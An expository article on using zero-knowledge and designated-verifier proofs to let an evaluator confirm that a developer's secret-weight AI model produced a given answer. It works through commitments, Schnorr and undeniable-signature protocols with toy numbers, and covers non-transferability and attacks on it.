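# Designated-verifier zero-knowledge proofs for checking AI computation

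## Proving that a model was run as claimed

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Cryptographers have studied such proofs since the mid-1980s but began applying them to machine learning much more recently. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies dating from June 2017 onward. In this field, the prover typically claims that a particular model gave a particular output, while keeping the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) secret.

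A designated-verifier proof is one that the prover makes for a single chosen party. The term can mean that only this party can check the proof, or that anyone can check it but only this party has reason to believe the result. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), which proposes such proofs for auditing AI agents, claims both properties.

### A developer, an evaluator and a competitor

Suppose an AI developer serves a language model over the internet and keeps the weights secret. An outside evaluator, perhaps a government institute, tested the model some months ago. The evaluator now sends the service a prompt, gets an answer, and wants to know whether the answer came from the model it tested. The developer is willing to show this to the evaluator. A competitor would also like to know how the model did in the tests and whether the developer has since replaced it.

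The evaluator has reason to doubt that the provider runs the advertised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists substitutes that a provider may serve under the same name: a smaller model of the same family, a version with lower numerical precision, a fine-tuned variant, or another company's model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a "Volkswagen scenario", named after the carmaker whose engines ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. In this scenario, a vendor fine-tunes a model for safety, which sacrifices some performance. The vendor reports the safety results, then serves the model without the fine-tuning.

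For models with published weights, an auditor can partly check which model was run by examining the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, scores each answer by how improbable it is under the claimed model and counts the outliers. In simulated audits of 200 requests, with a provider that answered a tenth of them using the main substitute model under test, the method detected the substitution 33% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the settings. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. But the auditor has to run the claimed model to compute the scores. The earlier *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) covers only open-weight models for essentially the same reason, since its test needs reference answers. If the model is secret, an evaluator has nothing to compare the answers with, and the developer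 doesn't want to hand over the weights.

### The statement

The developer first publishes a model commitment, C, which is a short value computed from the model's weights. The commitment must be binding, meaning that the developer cannot later present different weights as the ones used to make C, and hiding, meaning that C reveals nothing about the weights (Goldwasser, Kolli and Anand, *Verification in ML*, lecture notes, 2026).

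The simplest commitment to a model is a hash of its weights, a fixed-length fingerprint, which is what South and colleagues publish. A hash alone binds the developer well to those weights but hides them imperfectly, because anyone who suspects that the developer is serving a particular open model can hash that model and compare. Mixing in a secret random number r removes this problem. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) uses a scheme of this kind for single values, the Pedersen commitment C = vG + rH, where v is the value and G and H are fixed public elements of a mathematical group. C looks like a random element of that group whatever the value of v.

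The developer then claims:

*I know weights W that match commitment C, and y = f(W, x).*

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and f is the architecture, the sequence of operations that turns the weights and prompt into an answer. The parts divide as follows in the running example.

| Part of the claim | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Architecture f, commitment C | Everyone |
| Prompt x, answer y, the proof | Developer and evaluator |
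| Weights W, random number r, all intermediate values | Developer only |

Cryptographers call the last row the witness. They usually call x and y "public inputs", as Peng and colleagues do, but this means only that the verifier needs them to run the check. The developer and the evaluator can keep x and y to themselves, and an outsider who obtains the proof can't check it without them. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) also covers hidden prompts with public weights, and the case where both are hidden; the prover publishes a hash of whatever it hides. The architecture is harder to hide, which is a drawback for a developer that guards it as closely as its weights. *TeleSparse* (2025) assumes that the verifier knows the architecture, and South and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs leak its general form.

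To answer the evaluator's question, the developer uses the same C to prove both the outputs that the evaluator scored during testing and any answer from the live service that the evaluator later challenges. If the developer cannot produce a proof under C, it fails the challenge. South and colleagues add that the developer can reply to users at once and prove the answers afterwards.

### What the statement leaves out

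The proof shows that the developer can get y from x with the committed weights, but not that the service used those weights when it first replied. South and colleagues acknowledge that if a cheaper model happened to give the same answer, the proof would still pass verification. Their remedy is to challenge often and unpredictably. Suppose the developer answers a tenth of all requests with a substitute whose answers always differ from the committed model's, and the evaluator challenges 44 answers at random. The chance that at least one challenge lands on a substituted answer is 1 − 0.9⁴⁴, or about 99%. Unlike statistical audits, this method needs no reference copy of the model, but the developer must produce 44 computationally intensive proofs.

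The proof also doesn't show that the model is safe or accurate. The equation y = f(W, x) holds for a dangerous model as well as for a harmless one, and Goldwasser and colleagues list accuracy, robustness, fairness and safety as separate things for a client to verify. A developer can prove a larger statement, such as that the committed model scored 85% on a named test set, which Peng and colleagues call verifiable testing. That proof covers only that score on that set. South and colleagues point out that a developer could train a bad model to do well on the chosen benchmarks and then serve that same model, which would pass every check.

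The last gap is that C does not link the committed weights to the product name on the developer's website, or to the model that other customers receive. Gopalakrishna, whose system proves that a client's order is under a limit, stresses a similar gap: the proof concerns the committed number and cannot show that this number is the one in the order records. The evaluator can be sure that C stands for the model it tested if it demanded proofs under C while testing. Anyone else has to rely on the developer's word that C is a commitment to "the flagship model".

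### Four properties

Completeness means that the verifier accepts an honest prover's proof of a true statement. Without it, a failed check would not be evidence of cheating.

Soundness means that a prover with limited computing power cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. Without it, the developer could serve a cheaper model than the one claimed and still attach a proof that passes verification.

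A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Without this property, an evaluator that collected enough proofs might piece together the model's weights. The formal test uses a simulator, an algorithm that does not know the secret. If nobody can tell the simulator's output apart from what the verifier sees in a real exchange, the verifier learns nothing from the exchange that it could not have produced alone.

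Succinctness means that the proof is far shorter, and far faster to check, than the computation. Without it, the evaluator would need computing resources on the scale of the developer's. South and colleagues proved an output of a small language model with about 250,000 parameters. The 0.7-megabyte proof took 46 minutes to make and 2.7 seconds to check. A model that small runs in well under a second, so checking the proof was slower than running the model. Succinctness saves the evaluator work only with larger models. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, reports proofs of constant size for a version of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The proofs in both papers are publicly verifiable, and neither paper covers designated verifiers, but the four definitions apply to both kinds of proof.

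The definition of soundness assumes a prover with limited computing power. Strictly speaking, a system that is sound only under this assumption is an *argument*, and a prover with enough computing power could make the verifier accept a false statement. A *proof* is sound against any prover, however powerful. Succinct systems are arguments because, as Nitulescu explains in the introductory survey *zk-SNARKs*, a true proof would require the prover to send roughly as much information as the witness contains, unless some widely held beliefs in complexity theory are wrong. For a large language model, that would mean sending about as much data as the weights. Most of the literature calls both "proofs", which is harmless as long as readers remember that the guarantee depends on certain mathematical problems being hard.

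The words "I know" also require the developer to show that it holds weights behind C that give y. Proving only that such weights *exist* would be pointless, because with a commitment like Pedersen's, every possible value matches every C for some choice of r, so such weights exist for nearly any y. Cryptographers make this requirement precise with an extractor, an algorithm that can recover the witness from any prover that succeeds, given access to the prover's inner workings. A zk-SNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a system that has this property, is zero-knowledge and succinct, and needs only one message from prover to verifier.

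### Random challenges, and a hash in their place

In the first zero-knowledge proofs, the prover and verifier exchanged messages. The prover commits to something, the verifier asks a random question about it, and a cheating prover cannot prepare for every question. The Schnorr protocol, which Nitulescu uses as an example, is short enough to work through with small numbers. All arithmetic is modulo 23, and the base is g = 2, whose powers repeat after 11 steps. The prover wants to show that it knows the secret s = 7, and the public value is h = 2⁷ = 13.

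1. The prover picks a random number k = 4 and sends a = 2⁴ = 16.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, e = 3.
3. The prover answers with z = e·s + k = 25, which is 3 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that gᶻ = hᵉ·a. Both sides come to 8.

Suppose the prover could also answer a second challenge, say e = 5, for the same a. The correct answer is z = 6, and anyone who has both answers can compute the secret s as (6 − 3)/(5 − 3) = 7 modulo 11. A prover who does not know s can therefore answer at most one of the eleven possible challenges, and its chance of being sent that one is negligible in a group of realistic size. An extractor recovers s in the same way, by running the prover, rewinding it, and sending a different challenge.

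The protocol is zero knowledge because anyone can produce a valid transcript without knowing s by doing the steps out of order. For example, someone can choose e = 2 and z = 5 first, then compute the a that fits, which is 4. The check passes because both sides are 9. A record of the conversation is therefore no evidence to an outsider, at least if the verifier chose its challenge at random. The verifier itself is convinced because it received a before choosing e.

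Proofs about neural networks follow the same pattern at enormously greater length. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the prover first writes the computation as a set of algebraic constraints, small equations between whole numbers in a finite range, and then shows that it knows values for all the intermediate variables that satisfy them. (Real models use floating-point numbers, so the developer must first convert them to integers.)

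A live conversation requires the verifier to be online, and every new verifier needs a new conversation. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way to avoid this when the verifier sends only random numbers. The prover computes the challenge e itself by hashing the statement and its own first message a, so e = Hash(statement, a). The prover cannot control the hash's output, and it can no longer choose e first and construct a to fit, because e is not fixed until a is. The result is a single message, and any reader can recompute the hash and run the check.

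The hash must cover the whole statement and its context. In Gopalakrishna's system, the context includes a fresh number for each request and the identities of both parties, so nobody can replay an old proof for a new purpose. The method's security argument assumes that the hash is a perfectly random function, which no real hash is. Nitulescu describes the result as heuristic, and researchers have found systems in which the method fails.

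Fiat–Shamir is one way to get a single-message proof. Other methods use a setup that produces a verification key in advance, and Nitulescu notes that in some of these only the verifier holds the key. Most systems built for machine learning make the key public.

### What a publicly verifiable proof gives away

Wang presents it as a benefit that the provider publishes a hash of its weights and anyone can verify an output. South and colleagues also want developers to publish their evaluation results together with the proofs. This is the right design for a developer addressing its customers at large.

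Public verifiability is a problem for the developer in the running example because the truth of a statement is sometimes sensitive. Zero knowledge is meant to protect W, not the statement, and a publicly verifiable proof convinces the competitor as thoroughly as it convinces the evaluator.

One such case is a bad test result. Suppose the evaluator asks the model for working attack code and gets it, and the developer proves that the answer came from the committed model so that both sides can study the failure. If only the prompt and answer leak, the developer can call them a fabrication, and outsiders have little evidence to check that claim. If the proof leaks too, outsiders can verify that the model produced the answer. South and colleagues count this as a strength of their system and call it non-repudiation, which means that the provider cannot deny the results once the proofs are public.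 They also note that published outputs could help a rival train a copycat model, or let a reader work out error rates for groups that the provider never meant to report on. They suggest proving only the overall score and hiding the individual outputs. This reveals less, but anyone who obtains the proof can still verify the score.

The other case involves a person. In Gopalakrishna's example, a trading agent proves that a retail client's order is within that client's limit, and the amount never leaves the agent. Gopalakrishna treats the amount as personal data under European law because it relates to an identified person. By the same reasoning, the yes-or-no answer also relates to that person. Anyone who obtains the proof and can link the order to the client learns for certain that the client placed an order within the limit. A hospital that proved a model's verdict on a patient would have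 a worse version of this problem, because the verdict is part of what the proof confirms.

Encrypting the proof in transit stops eavesdroppers from reading it, but the evaluator can still decrypt it and pass it, with the prompt and the answer, to anyone.

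## What it means that only one party is convinced

"Designated verifier" can mean a limit on who can check a proof or a limit on who has reason to believe it, and a system can have either property without the other.

### Two definitions

A proof system has secret-key verification if only the holder of a secret key can run the check. Li and Zhang give the usual definition for zk-SNARKs in *Designated-Verifier zk-SNARKs Made Easy*. The checking algorithm in a publicly verifiable system uses only public parameters. In a designated-verifier system, the setup that generates those parameters also produces a secret verification key, which the checking algorithm needs. The system is secure only while this key stays secret.

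A proof is non-transferable if the verifier could have made an indistinguishable one without the prover's help. This definition does not specify who can run the check.

Encrypting a proof stops outsiders from checking it, but it doesn't stop the evaluator from using the proof to convince them. If the developer encrypts a publicly verifiable proof with the evaluator's public key, a competitor who intercepts it can't check it, but the evaluator can decrypt the proof and post it online with C, x and y. The evaluator doesn't know the weights W, so by soundness it could not have made the proof itself. Readers therefore have as much reason to believe the claim as the evaluator had.

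Researchers count this as a designated-verifier zk-SNARK in which the decryption key is the verification key. Li and Zhang note that it also permits a weaker form of zero knowledge, in which the proof hides the prover's secret only from those who lack the key. A developer that relied on this weaker form would have no guarantee that the evaluator learned nothing about the weights.

The reverse case is a proof that anyone can check but only one party has reason to believe. A two-party ring signature shows that one of two people signed a message, but not which one. If the two are the developer and the evaluator, the evaluator knows it did not sign, so the developer must have. Everyone else can confirm that the signature is valid but can't tell who made it. Li and Zhang's own proofs apply the same idea to zk-SNARKs by proving that either the claim is true or the prover holds the verifier's secret.

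| | The evaluator could have made the proof | The evaluator could not have made it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can check it | Li and Zhang's proofs | Ordinary zk-SNARK |
| Only the key holder can check it | Li and Zhang's proofs, encrypted to the evaluator | Ordinary zk-SNARK, encrypted to the evaluator |

Only the proofs in the left-hand column are non-transferable.

### Signatures that need the signer's help

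The idea of limiting who is convinced began with signatures. Anyone can copy a digital signature exactly, which is useful for public announcements. But Chaum and van Antwerpen (1990) warned in *Undeniable Signatures* that certified copies of commercially or personally sensitive commitments could help blackmailers and industrial spies. They proposed a signature that nobody can verify without the signer's cooperation.

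The small group from the Schnorr example, the powers of 2 modulo 23 with exponents modulo 11, is enough to show how this works. The signer's secret is 7 and its public key is 2⁷ = 13. Its signature on the message m = 6 is z = 6⁷ = 3.

1. The recipient picks two secret random numbers, a = 2 and b = 3, and sends the challenge zᵃ · 13ᵇ = 16.
2. The signer reverses its secret exponent. The inverse of 7 modulo 11 is 8, so it returns 16⁸ = 12.
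3. The recipient computes mᵃ · 2ᵇ, which is also 12, and accepts.

If z were not a valid signature, the signer would have at most a one in eleven chance of giving the expected answer, no matter how much computing power it had. In a group of realistic size, the chance is negligible.

The recipient can work out the right answer before the signer gives it, so a record of the session is worthless as evidence. Anyone who knows a and b can write both the challenge and the response, even for a false signature. For example, with z = 9, the challenge becomes 6, the expected response is still 12, and the fake record passes the check.

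Undeniable signatures let the signer control when someone verifies a signature, but not who is convinced. Desmedt and Yung (1991), in *Weaknesses of Undeniable Signature Schemes*, described how several verifiers could set the challenge jointly while the signer believed it was dealing with one. Chaum (1991), in *Some Weaknesses of "Weaknesses of Undeniable Signatures"*, replied that such cheaters could not rely on each other, because one who learned the secret values used to form the challenge could invent the signer's response and make the others accept a false signature.

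Three years later, Jakobsson's *Blackmailing using Undeniable Signatures* closed that gap in the attack. Each hidden verifier chooses its own secret pair of numbers, a and b, and uses them to compute a piece of the challenge. The visible verifier multiplies the pieces together, sends the product to the signer, and must commit to the signer's response before the hidden verifiers reveal their numbers. Because it does not yet know the combined a and b, it could not have invented the response, so each hidden verifier can conclude that the signer gave it. In Jakobsson's scenario, the visible verifier withholds the last message and threatens to send it to the signer's enemies unless the signer obeys.

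The remedy was to give the verifier the power to forge proofs instead of relying on the conversation. *Private Signature and Proof Systems* (Chaum, 1996), a patent filed in May 1994, describes proofs that the prover sends as a single message and that the intended recipient can forge using a secret. A genuine proof convinces the recipient because it knows that nobody else can forge one and which proofs it has forged itself. Other people don't know whether the recipient has forged any proofs, or which ones.

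Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo published the same idea that year in *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (1996) and gave it the name now in use. Guilin Wang later found, in *An Attack on Not-interactive Designated Verifier Proofs for Undeniable Signatures* (2003), that a dishonest signer could get invalid signatures accepted under their single-message scheme. This flaw breaks the soundness of that scheme but does not affect the definition.

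### The definition by simulation

The 1996 definition compares two situations. In the first, the developer proves a claim to the evaluator, and the evaluator then tries to convince the competitor by any method it likes. In the second, the developer takes no part and the evaluator deals with the competitor alone. The evaluator is a designated verifier if, for every method it could use in the first situation, it could do something in the second that leaves the competitor unable to tell the two situations apart.

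Jakobsson and colleagues describe their definitions as informal. Li and Zhang turn the idea into a precise test for zk-SNARKs, which amounts to a guessing game. A referee tosses a coin. On heads, the outsider receives a proof that the prover made with its secret witness, and on tails, one that the verifier made with its verification key and no witness. The outsider also gets the verification key. The system passes if, for every outsider with limited computing power,

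Pr[the outsider guesses the coin] ≤ ½ + ε,

where ε is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the keys get longer.

A zero-knowledge proof can be transferable, even though zero knowledge requires a simulator that produces convincing transcripts without the witness. As Li and Zhang explain, the zero-knowledge simulator for a zk-SNARK uses a trapdoor, a secret behind the public parameters that neither the prover nor the verifier holds. This simulator exists to support a mathematical argument, and nobody can run it in practice. The simulator for non-transferability uses only the verifier's own key, so the evaluator can run it. An outsider can therefore dismiss the possibility that an ordinary zk-SNARK was simulated, but not the possibility that the evaluator forged a designated-verifier proof on its own computer.

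The evaluator must also be able to forge proofs of false claims. If it could forge only proofs of true claims, a valid proof would still be good evidence for the claim, whoever made it. Jakobsson and colleagues state that their verifier can produce a proof whether or not the claim is true. Li and Zhang's formal game uses only true statements, but in their construction the verifier's secret is enough to make a valid proof of any statement, including a false one.

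Something similar had long been possible for plain messages. Jakobsson and colleagues note that if two parties share a secret key and one sends the other a message encrypted with it, the recipient knows who wrote the message but can't prove it to anyone else, because the recipient could have encrypted the same message. Their paper added a way to do this for proofs, where the recipient does not know the secret that the proof is about.

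Because anyone with the evaluator's secret key can forge proofs, the evaluator learns from a valid proof that either the claim is true or someone else has obtained the key. An evaluator that guards its key can ignore the second possibility. A prover with enough computing power could still calculate the key from public information, which is one reason these systems are, strictly speaking, arguments rather than proofs.

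The definition also restricts only the verifier. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya stress in *An Identity Escrow Scheme with Appointed Verifiers* that the prover in a designated-verifier system can still issue a proof that everyone can check. In the running example, the developer can prove a good test result to the evaluator privately and publish a public proof of the same result a month later. The developer can also keep a bad result private, so outsiders may learn something when no public proof appears.

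Jakobsson and colleagues worked out their examples for signatures, and Li and Zhang tested theirs on general-purpose circuits. Neither paper applies its definition to claims about neural networks, but the definitions extend to such claims because Li and Zhang's covers any statement that a zk-SNARK can prove.

### Two meanings of "strong"

Some papers promise a "strong designated verifier", and the word has two meanings.

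A non-transferable proof can still convince an outsider who trusts the verifier too much, as the appendix to the 1996 paper explains. Suppose a thief copies such a proof from a government institute's files and sends it to a newspaper that is certain the institute would never forge one. The newspaper knows that the institute could have made the proof but rules this out, so it concludes that the developer made it and believes the claim. The stronger definition therefore requires that the *thief* could have produced whatever they show the newspaper, without help from the developer or the institute.

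Jakobsson and colleagues suggest meeting this definition by having the prover also encrypt the proof with the verifier's public key, using randomised encryption. The newspaper can't tell the stolen ciphertext from a random string of the same length, which the thief could have made up, and an honest institute will not decrypt it for strangers. The proof must still be forgeable, because encryption alone would stop the thief but not an evaluator that wanted to publish the proof.

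Li and Zhang consider an outsider who has the verification key as well as the proof, perhaps because the evaluator lost a storage device, gave in to threats or chose to share the key. This outsider can run the check and see that the proof is valid. Li and Zhang call the system strong if the outsider still can't tell whether the prover or the verifier made the proof. They compare this to forward secrecy in encrypted messaging, where a leaked key does not expose earlier conversations. The encrypted zk-SNARK in the table does not meet their definition, because anyone with the key can decrypt it and find a proof that only the developer could have made.

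A system can be strong in Li and Zhang's sense without being strong in the 1996 sense. Their proofs need no encryption, so a newspaper that trusts the institute can check a stolen proof and believe it. The protection in the 1996 appendix lasts only as long as the key stays secret. If the thief steals the key too, the newspaper can decrypt the proof and believe it because it trusts the institute.

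### Hard cases

Suppose the evaluator receives a proof and then gives its secret key to the competitor. Secret-key verification then fails, because it depends on nobody else having the key. Non-transferability still holds, because the evaluator could have made the proof itself, and Jakobsson and colleagues say explicitly that the property survives when the verifier shares all its secrets. The evaluator mainly harms itself, since the competitor can now forge proofs too and the evaluator can no longer be sure that the next one came from the developer.

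Jakobsson and colleagues exclude an extreme case, which they call the "suicide attack". The verifier gives the attacker its secret data, including its key, and then destroys itself, along with every alias under which it might act. If this happens before a proof arrives, the attacker is the only holder of the key when it receives the proof. It is convinced because it knows that it did not forge the proof and that the original verifier no longer exists to have done so. Jakobsson and colleagues reply that the attacker has in effect become the verifier. The same could happen without an attack if an institute closed and passed its key to a successor, and the developer would want to know about it.

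Coercion is one of the threats the 1996 paper was meant to address. A voting centre wants to show a voter that it counted her vote, but a coercer might then force her to prove how she voted. If the proof is non-transferable, she can forge one that shows whatever the coercer wants. An evaluator's staff could do the same under threat, handing over both a genuine proof that the model wrote attack code and a forged proof that it refused. The proofs remain non-transferable even if the staff surrender their key, because the coercer still could not tell which one was genuine. Secret-key verification alone would not protect the staff once they surrendered the key.

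The defence works only if the victims have a chance to forge something. In the "demon attack", which the 1996 paper also excludes, the attacker locks up the verifier and all its aliases, cuts them off from everyone else, and forces them to perform calculations it chooses and prove the results correct. Non-transferability fails because the verifier can no longer use its own key freely. The paper calls it realistic to assume that a verifier keeps some ability to reach its data, calculate and communicate, and adds that an attacker with total control has already achieved its goal.

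Hardware has made a mild form of the demon attack easier, and a willing verifier can carry it out on itself. Many ordinary devices support remote attestation, in which a protected part of the device certifies to someone elsewhere what it has observed or what program it is running. An evaluator could generate its key inside such hardware, under a program that checks proofs and never makes them, and show the competitor the certificate. The competitor would then know that the evaluator could not have forged the proof. Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan (2019), in *Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation*, studied this kind of attack on messaging apps such as Signal, whose protocols aim to leave no record that would convince a third party. According to their project page at Aalto University, purely cryptographic defences work against some attackers, while defences that use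 protected hardware can stop the attack completely. Their work concerns messages, but attestation also undermines designated-verifier proofs, which likewise depend on the recipient being able to forge them.

A hidden co-verifier defeats the non-transferability of an ordinary live proof without any special hardware. In the Schnorr example, the prover sends a = 16 and waits for a challenge. The evaluator passes this number to the competitor over the phone, the competitor replies with e = 3, and the evaluator relays the prover's answer, z = 3. The evaluator couldn't have faked this transcript in the usual way, by choosing e first and then constructing a, because the competitor chose e after receiving a. Working alone, the evaluator would have had only a one in eleven chance of guessing e in advance. Non-transferability fails here because the verifier didn't choose the challenge independently.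 The evaluator can also defeat it without an accomplice by computing e as a hash of the statement and a, which makes the transcript a Fiat–Shamir proof that anyone can check.

*Composability and On-Line Deniability* (2009) distinguishes two levels of protection. Off-line deniability protects against someone who records a session and later shows the record to a third party. On-line deniability also protects against a third party who is in contact with a participant during the session. The 1996 design resists this live contact because the verifier can use its key to answer any challenge the outsider sets, so a correct answer doesn't show that the developer was involved. A single-message proof resists it because there is no challenge for the outsider to choose. Neither protection works if the developer puts an ordinary digital signature on the message carrying the proof, because the signature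 shows outsiders where the proof came from.

The most awkward case is a verifier that can show it never knew its own key. All the arguments above assume that the evaluator *could* have forged the proof. If the evaluator can convince the competitor that it could not, the genuine proof becomes transferable. Jakobsson and colleagues describe two ways to do this:

- The evaluator produces its public key by some route that does not involve the secret key, and later reveals the route. It might, for example, hash a sentence to get the public key. Showing the sentence is good evidence that the evaluator does not know the matching secret.
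- The evaluator and the competitor generate the key together, and each keeps a share of the secret. The competitor never gives up its share, so it knows that the evaluator could not have forged anything alone.

Fiedler and Langrehr (2025) give an even simpler example in *On Deniable Authentication against Malicious Verifiers*. They display a long number that is the product of two secret primes, and say they know of no way to generate such a number without knowing the primes. But they don't know these primes, because they copied the number from the web server of a cryptographers' association, which uses it as its public key. An evaluator could register that key as its own. A proof that "the claim is true, or I know this secret key" would then convince everyone except the association.

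The 1996 remedy is to make the verifier prove to the prover that it knows its secret key before the main proof begins. Alternatively, the prover can encrypt the proof so that anyone who can read it can also forge one. These measures deal with the hashed sentence and the borrowed key but not the shared key, because the evaluator and the competitor can combine their shares to answer the developer's questions without either learning the whole secret. For that case, Jakobsson and colleagues turn to the authority that certifies public keys. The verifier can prove its knowledge of the secret key to the authority in a setting where it can't communicate with anyone else, for instance through a smart card. Otherwise, it must deposit the key with the authority, which everyone must then trust not to disclose or use it.

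More recent work suggests that the remedy is harder to get right than it looks. Fiedler and Langrehr reject the convenient option of having the evaluator publish a non-interactive zero-knowledge proof that it knows its key. In the usual kind of system, the extractor that recovers the key needs a trapdoor to the public parameters, and in practice nobody has that trapdoor. The extractor's existence therefore doesn't show that the evaluator can obtain the key. Their stricter definition requires that, however a verifier produces its public key, some algorithm with the same inputs and random choices can forge signatures that a judge can't tell from real ones.

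They built a signature scheme that meets this definition if its hash function behaves like a perfectly random function. They also showed that if indistinguishability obfuscation (a very powerful method of scrambling programs) exists, no scheme can meet the definition without that idealisation. Signal's opening handshakes fail a similar test for key exchange, because the assumption behind earlier arguments for their deniability turned out to be false. These results are about signatures and messaging, but Li and Zhang simply assume that the verifier holds its secret, so the same question arises for their zk-SNARKs.

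Supervised registration remains the practical answer. *Guaranteeing a Dishonest Party's Knowledge* (Fleischhacker and Rito, 2025) studies what setup deniable authentication requires and how to spread the work of registering each user's key. That work matters for a messaging service with millions of users. A developer with one evaluator needs to register only one key but must still find a registrar that both sides trust.

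Finally, the evaluator may tell the press that it checked the proof and the claim is true. Even if the press believes it, non-transferability holds in full, since the evaluator could have said the same thing without receiving a proof. But the press then trusts the verifier, which the scheme assumes outsiders don't do. Jakobsson and colleagues make this assumption openly, reasoning that an outsider who trusts the verifier not to forge transcripts could as well take its word for the claim.

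A verifier's behaviour can reveal as much as a statement would. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya give the example of a system with a single user, in which the verifier flashes a green light whenever it recognises a group member. Anyone who sees the light learns that the user belongs to the group, whatever cryptography the system uses, so their formal definition has to exclude conviction that arises this way. Similarly, if a government institute received a private proof on Monday and advised ministries to stop using the model on Tuesday, the competitor would draw conclusions about what the proof had shown.

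## Proving "the claim is true, or I am the verifier"

The evaluator can forge a proof only if it has something to use in place of the developer's secret. Jakobsson and colleagues let it use its own secret key by changing the statement the developer proves from a claim θ to "θ is true, or I know the evaluator's secret key".

The evaluator knows that it did not make the proof, so it concludes that θ is true, but a competitor can't rule out that the evaluator made it. The proof must hide which half of the statement the prover relied on, and zero knowledge ensures this.

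### A commitment that one party can reopen

The word "or" appears nowhere in the equations of the 1996 protocol, which proves claims about signatures. Its effect comes from a trapdoor commitment, which binds everyone except the holder of a secret key. Suppose the evaluator's secret key is xB and its public key is yB = g^xB. To commit to a number w, the developer picks a random r and computes

c = g^w · yB^r.

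To open the commitment, it reveals w and r. This is the Pedersen commitment from the first section, written with multiplication, with the evaluator's public key as one of the two fixed elements. (The lower-case c and w here have nothing to do with the model commitment C and the weights W.)

In the small group from the Schnorr example, the powers of 2 modulo 23, let the evaluator's secret key be 4, so its public key is 2⁴ = 16. The developer commits to w = 2 with r = 7 and gets c = 3. The evaluator can use its secret key to open the same c as 5, with r = 9, because 5 + 4·9 equals 2 + 4·7 modulo 11.

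The developer can't do this, because anyone with two different openings of one commitment can calculate the evaluator's secret key. Here, (2, 7) and (5, 9) give (2 − 5)/(9 − 7) = 4 modulo 11. Finding the key should be infeasible in a group of realistic size.

Jakobsson and colleagues also give a trapdoor commitment based on public-key encryption. The developer encrypts w and r separately with the evaluator's public key and combines the two ciphertexts bit by bit. The evaluator can forge proofs with the same private key it uses to decrypt messages: it chooses a new w, works out what the other ciphertext would have to be, and decrypts that ciphertext to find the matching r.

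A trapdoor commitment is enough to repair the live protocol for undeniable signatures. In the version the 1996 paper starts from, the signer commits to its response, the verifier reveals the numbers behind its challenge, and the signer then opens the commitment. The blackmail attack fails if the visible verifier has a trapdoor for the commitment, because it could then have committed to anything, waited for the hidden verifiers' numbers, and opened the commitment to whatever response they required.

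### The single-message protocol

The single-message protocol proves that s is the developer's undeniable signature on a message m. The developer has a secret key xA and a public key yA = g^xA, and the claim is that s = m^xA.

1. The developer picks random numbers w, r and t, and computes c = g^w · yB^r, G = g^t and M = m^t.
2. It hashes these three values to get h = Hash(c, G, M).
3. It computes the response d = t + xA(h + w), modulo the order of the group.
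4. It sends w, r, G, M and d to the evaluator.

The evaluator recomputes c and h and makes two checks:

- G · yA^(h+w) = g^d
- M · s^(h+w) = m^d

Without w, this would be an ordinary Fiat–Shamir proof with h as the challenge. Using h + w as the challenge instead does not help a dishonest developer. The developer fixes w when it computes c, and c is an input to the hash, so the developer can't adjust w after learning h.

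The evaluator can adjust w, because it can reopen c. It decides in advance what h + w will be and constructs the rest to fit:

1. The evaluator picks random numbers d, α and β, and computes c = g^α, G = g^d · yA^(−β) and M = m^d · s^(−β).
2. It hashes them to get h.
3. It sets w = β − h and r = (α − w)/xB.

The developer's secret xA appears nowhere in these steps, and they work whether or not s is a real signature.

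For a small example, let the developer's secret key be 3 and its public key 2³ = 8. The message is m = 9, so the true signature is 9³ = 16. The toy hash adds c, G and M and takes the remainder modulo 11. The table shows the developer's proof for the true signature, 16, beside the evaluator's forgery for a false one, 13.

| | Developer, s = 16 | Evaluator, s = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | w = 2, r = 7, t = 6 | d = 4, α = 9, β = 6 |
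| c | 2² · 16⁷ = 3 | 2⁹ = 6 |
| G | 2⁶ = 18 | 2⁴ · 8⁻⁶ = 3 |
| M | 9⁶ = 3 | 9⁴ · 13⁻⁶ = 1 |
| h | 3 + 18 + 3 = 24, which is 2 | 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 |
| Remaining values | d = 6 + 3·(2 + 2) = 18, which is 7 | w = 6 − 10, which is 7; r = (7's distance to 9)/4 = 2/4, which is 6 |
| Proof (w, r, G, M, d) | (2, 7, 18, 3, 7) | (7, 6, 3, 1, 4) |
| First check | 18 · 8⁴ = 13 and 2⁷ = 13 | 3 · 8⁶ = 16 and 2⁴ = 16 |
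| Second check | 3 · 16⁴ = 4 and 9⁷ = 4 | 1 · 13⁶ = 6 and 9⁴ = 6 |

Both proofs pass. The evaluator could also have produced the developer's exact proof, (2, 7, 18, 3, 7), by picking d = 7, α = 8 and β = 4 for s = 16. When the claim is true, every proof that the developer might send corresponds to exactly one set of choices by the evaluator, so even an outsider with unlimited computing power could not tell who made it.

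An outsider who could calculate the exponents would be able to detect a forgery for a false claim. The developer raises g and m to the same power t, but in the forgery G is 2⁸ and M is 9⁰. Calculating the exponents should be infeasible in a group of realistic size. In the lecture slides *Designated Verifier Signature Schemes*, Kamm (2005) calls a scheme perfectly non-transferable if real and simulated signatures have identical distributions. For a repaired version of the 1996 scheme, Kamm claims only computational non-transferability.

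The evaluator can believe the claim because of the same rewinding argument used for the Schnorr protocol. Suppose a prover could answer two different values of h for the same c, G and M. If it opened c to the same w both times, its two responses reveal xA and show that s = m^xA. If it opened c to two different values of w, the openings reveal xB. A prover that succeeds must therefore know either the signer's key, in which case the signature is genuine, or the evaluator's key.

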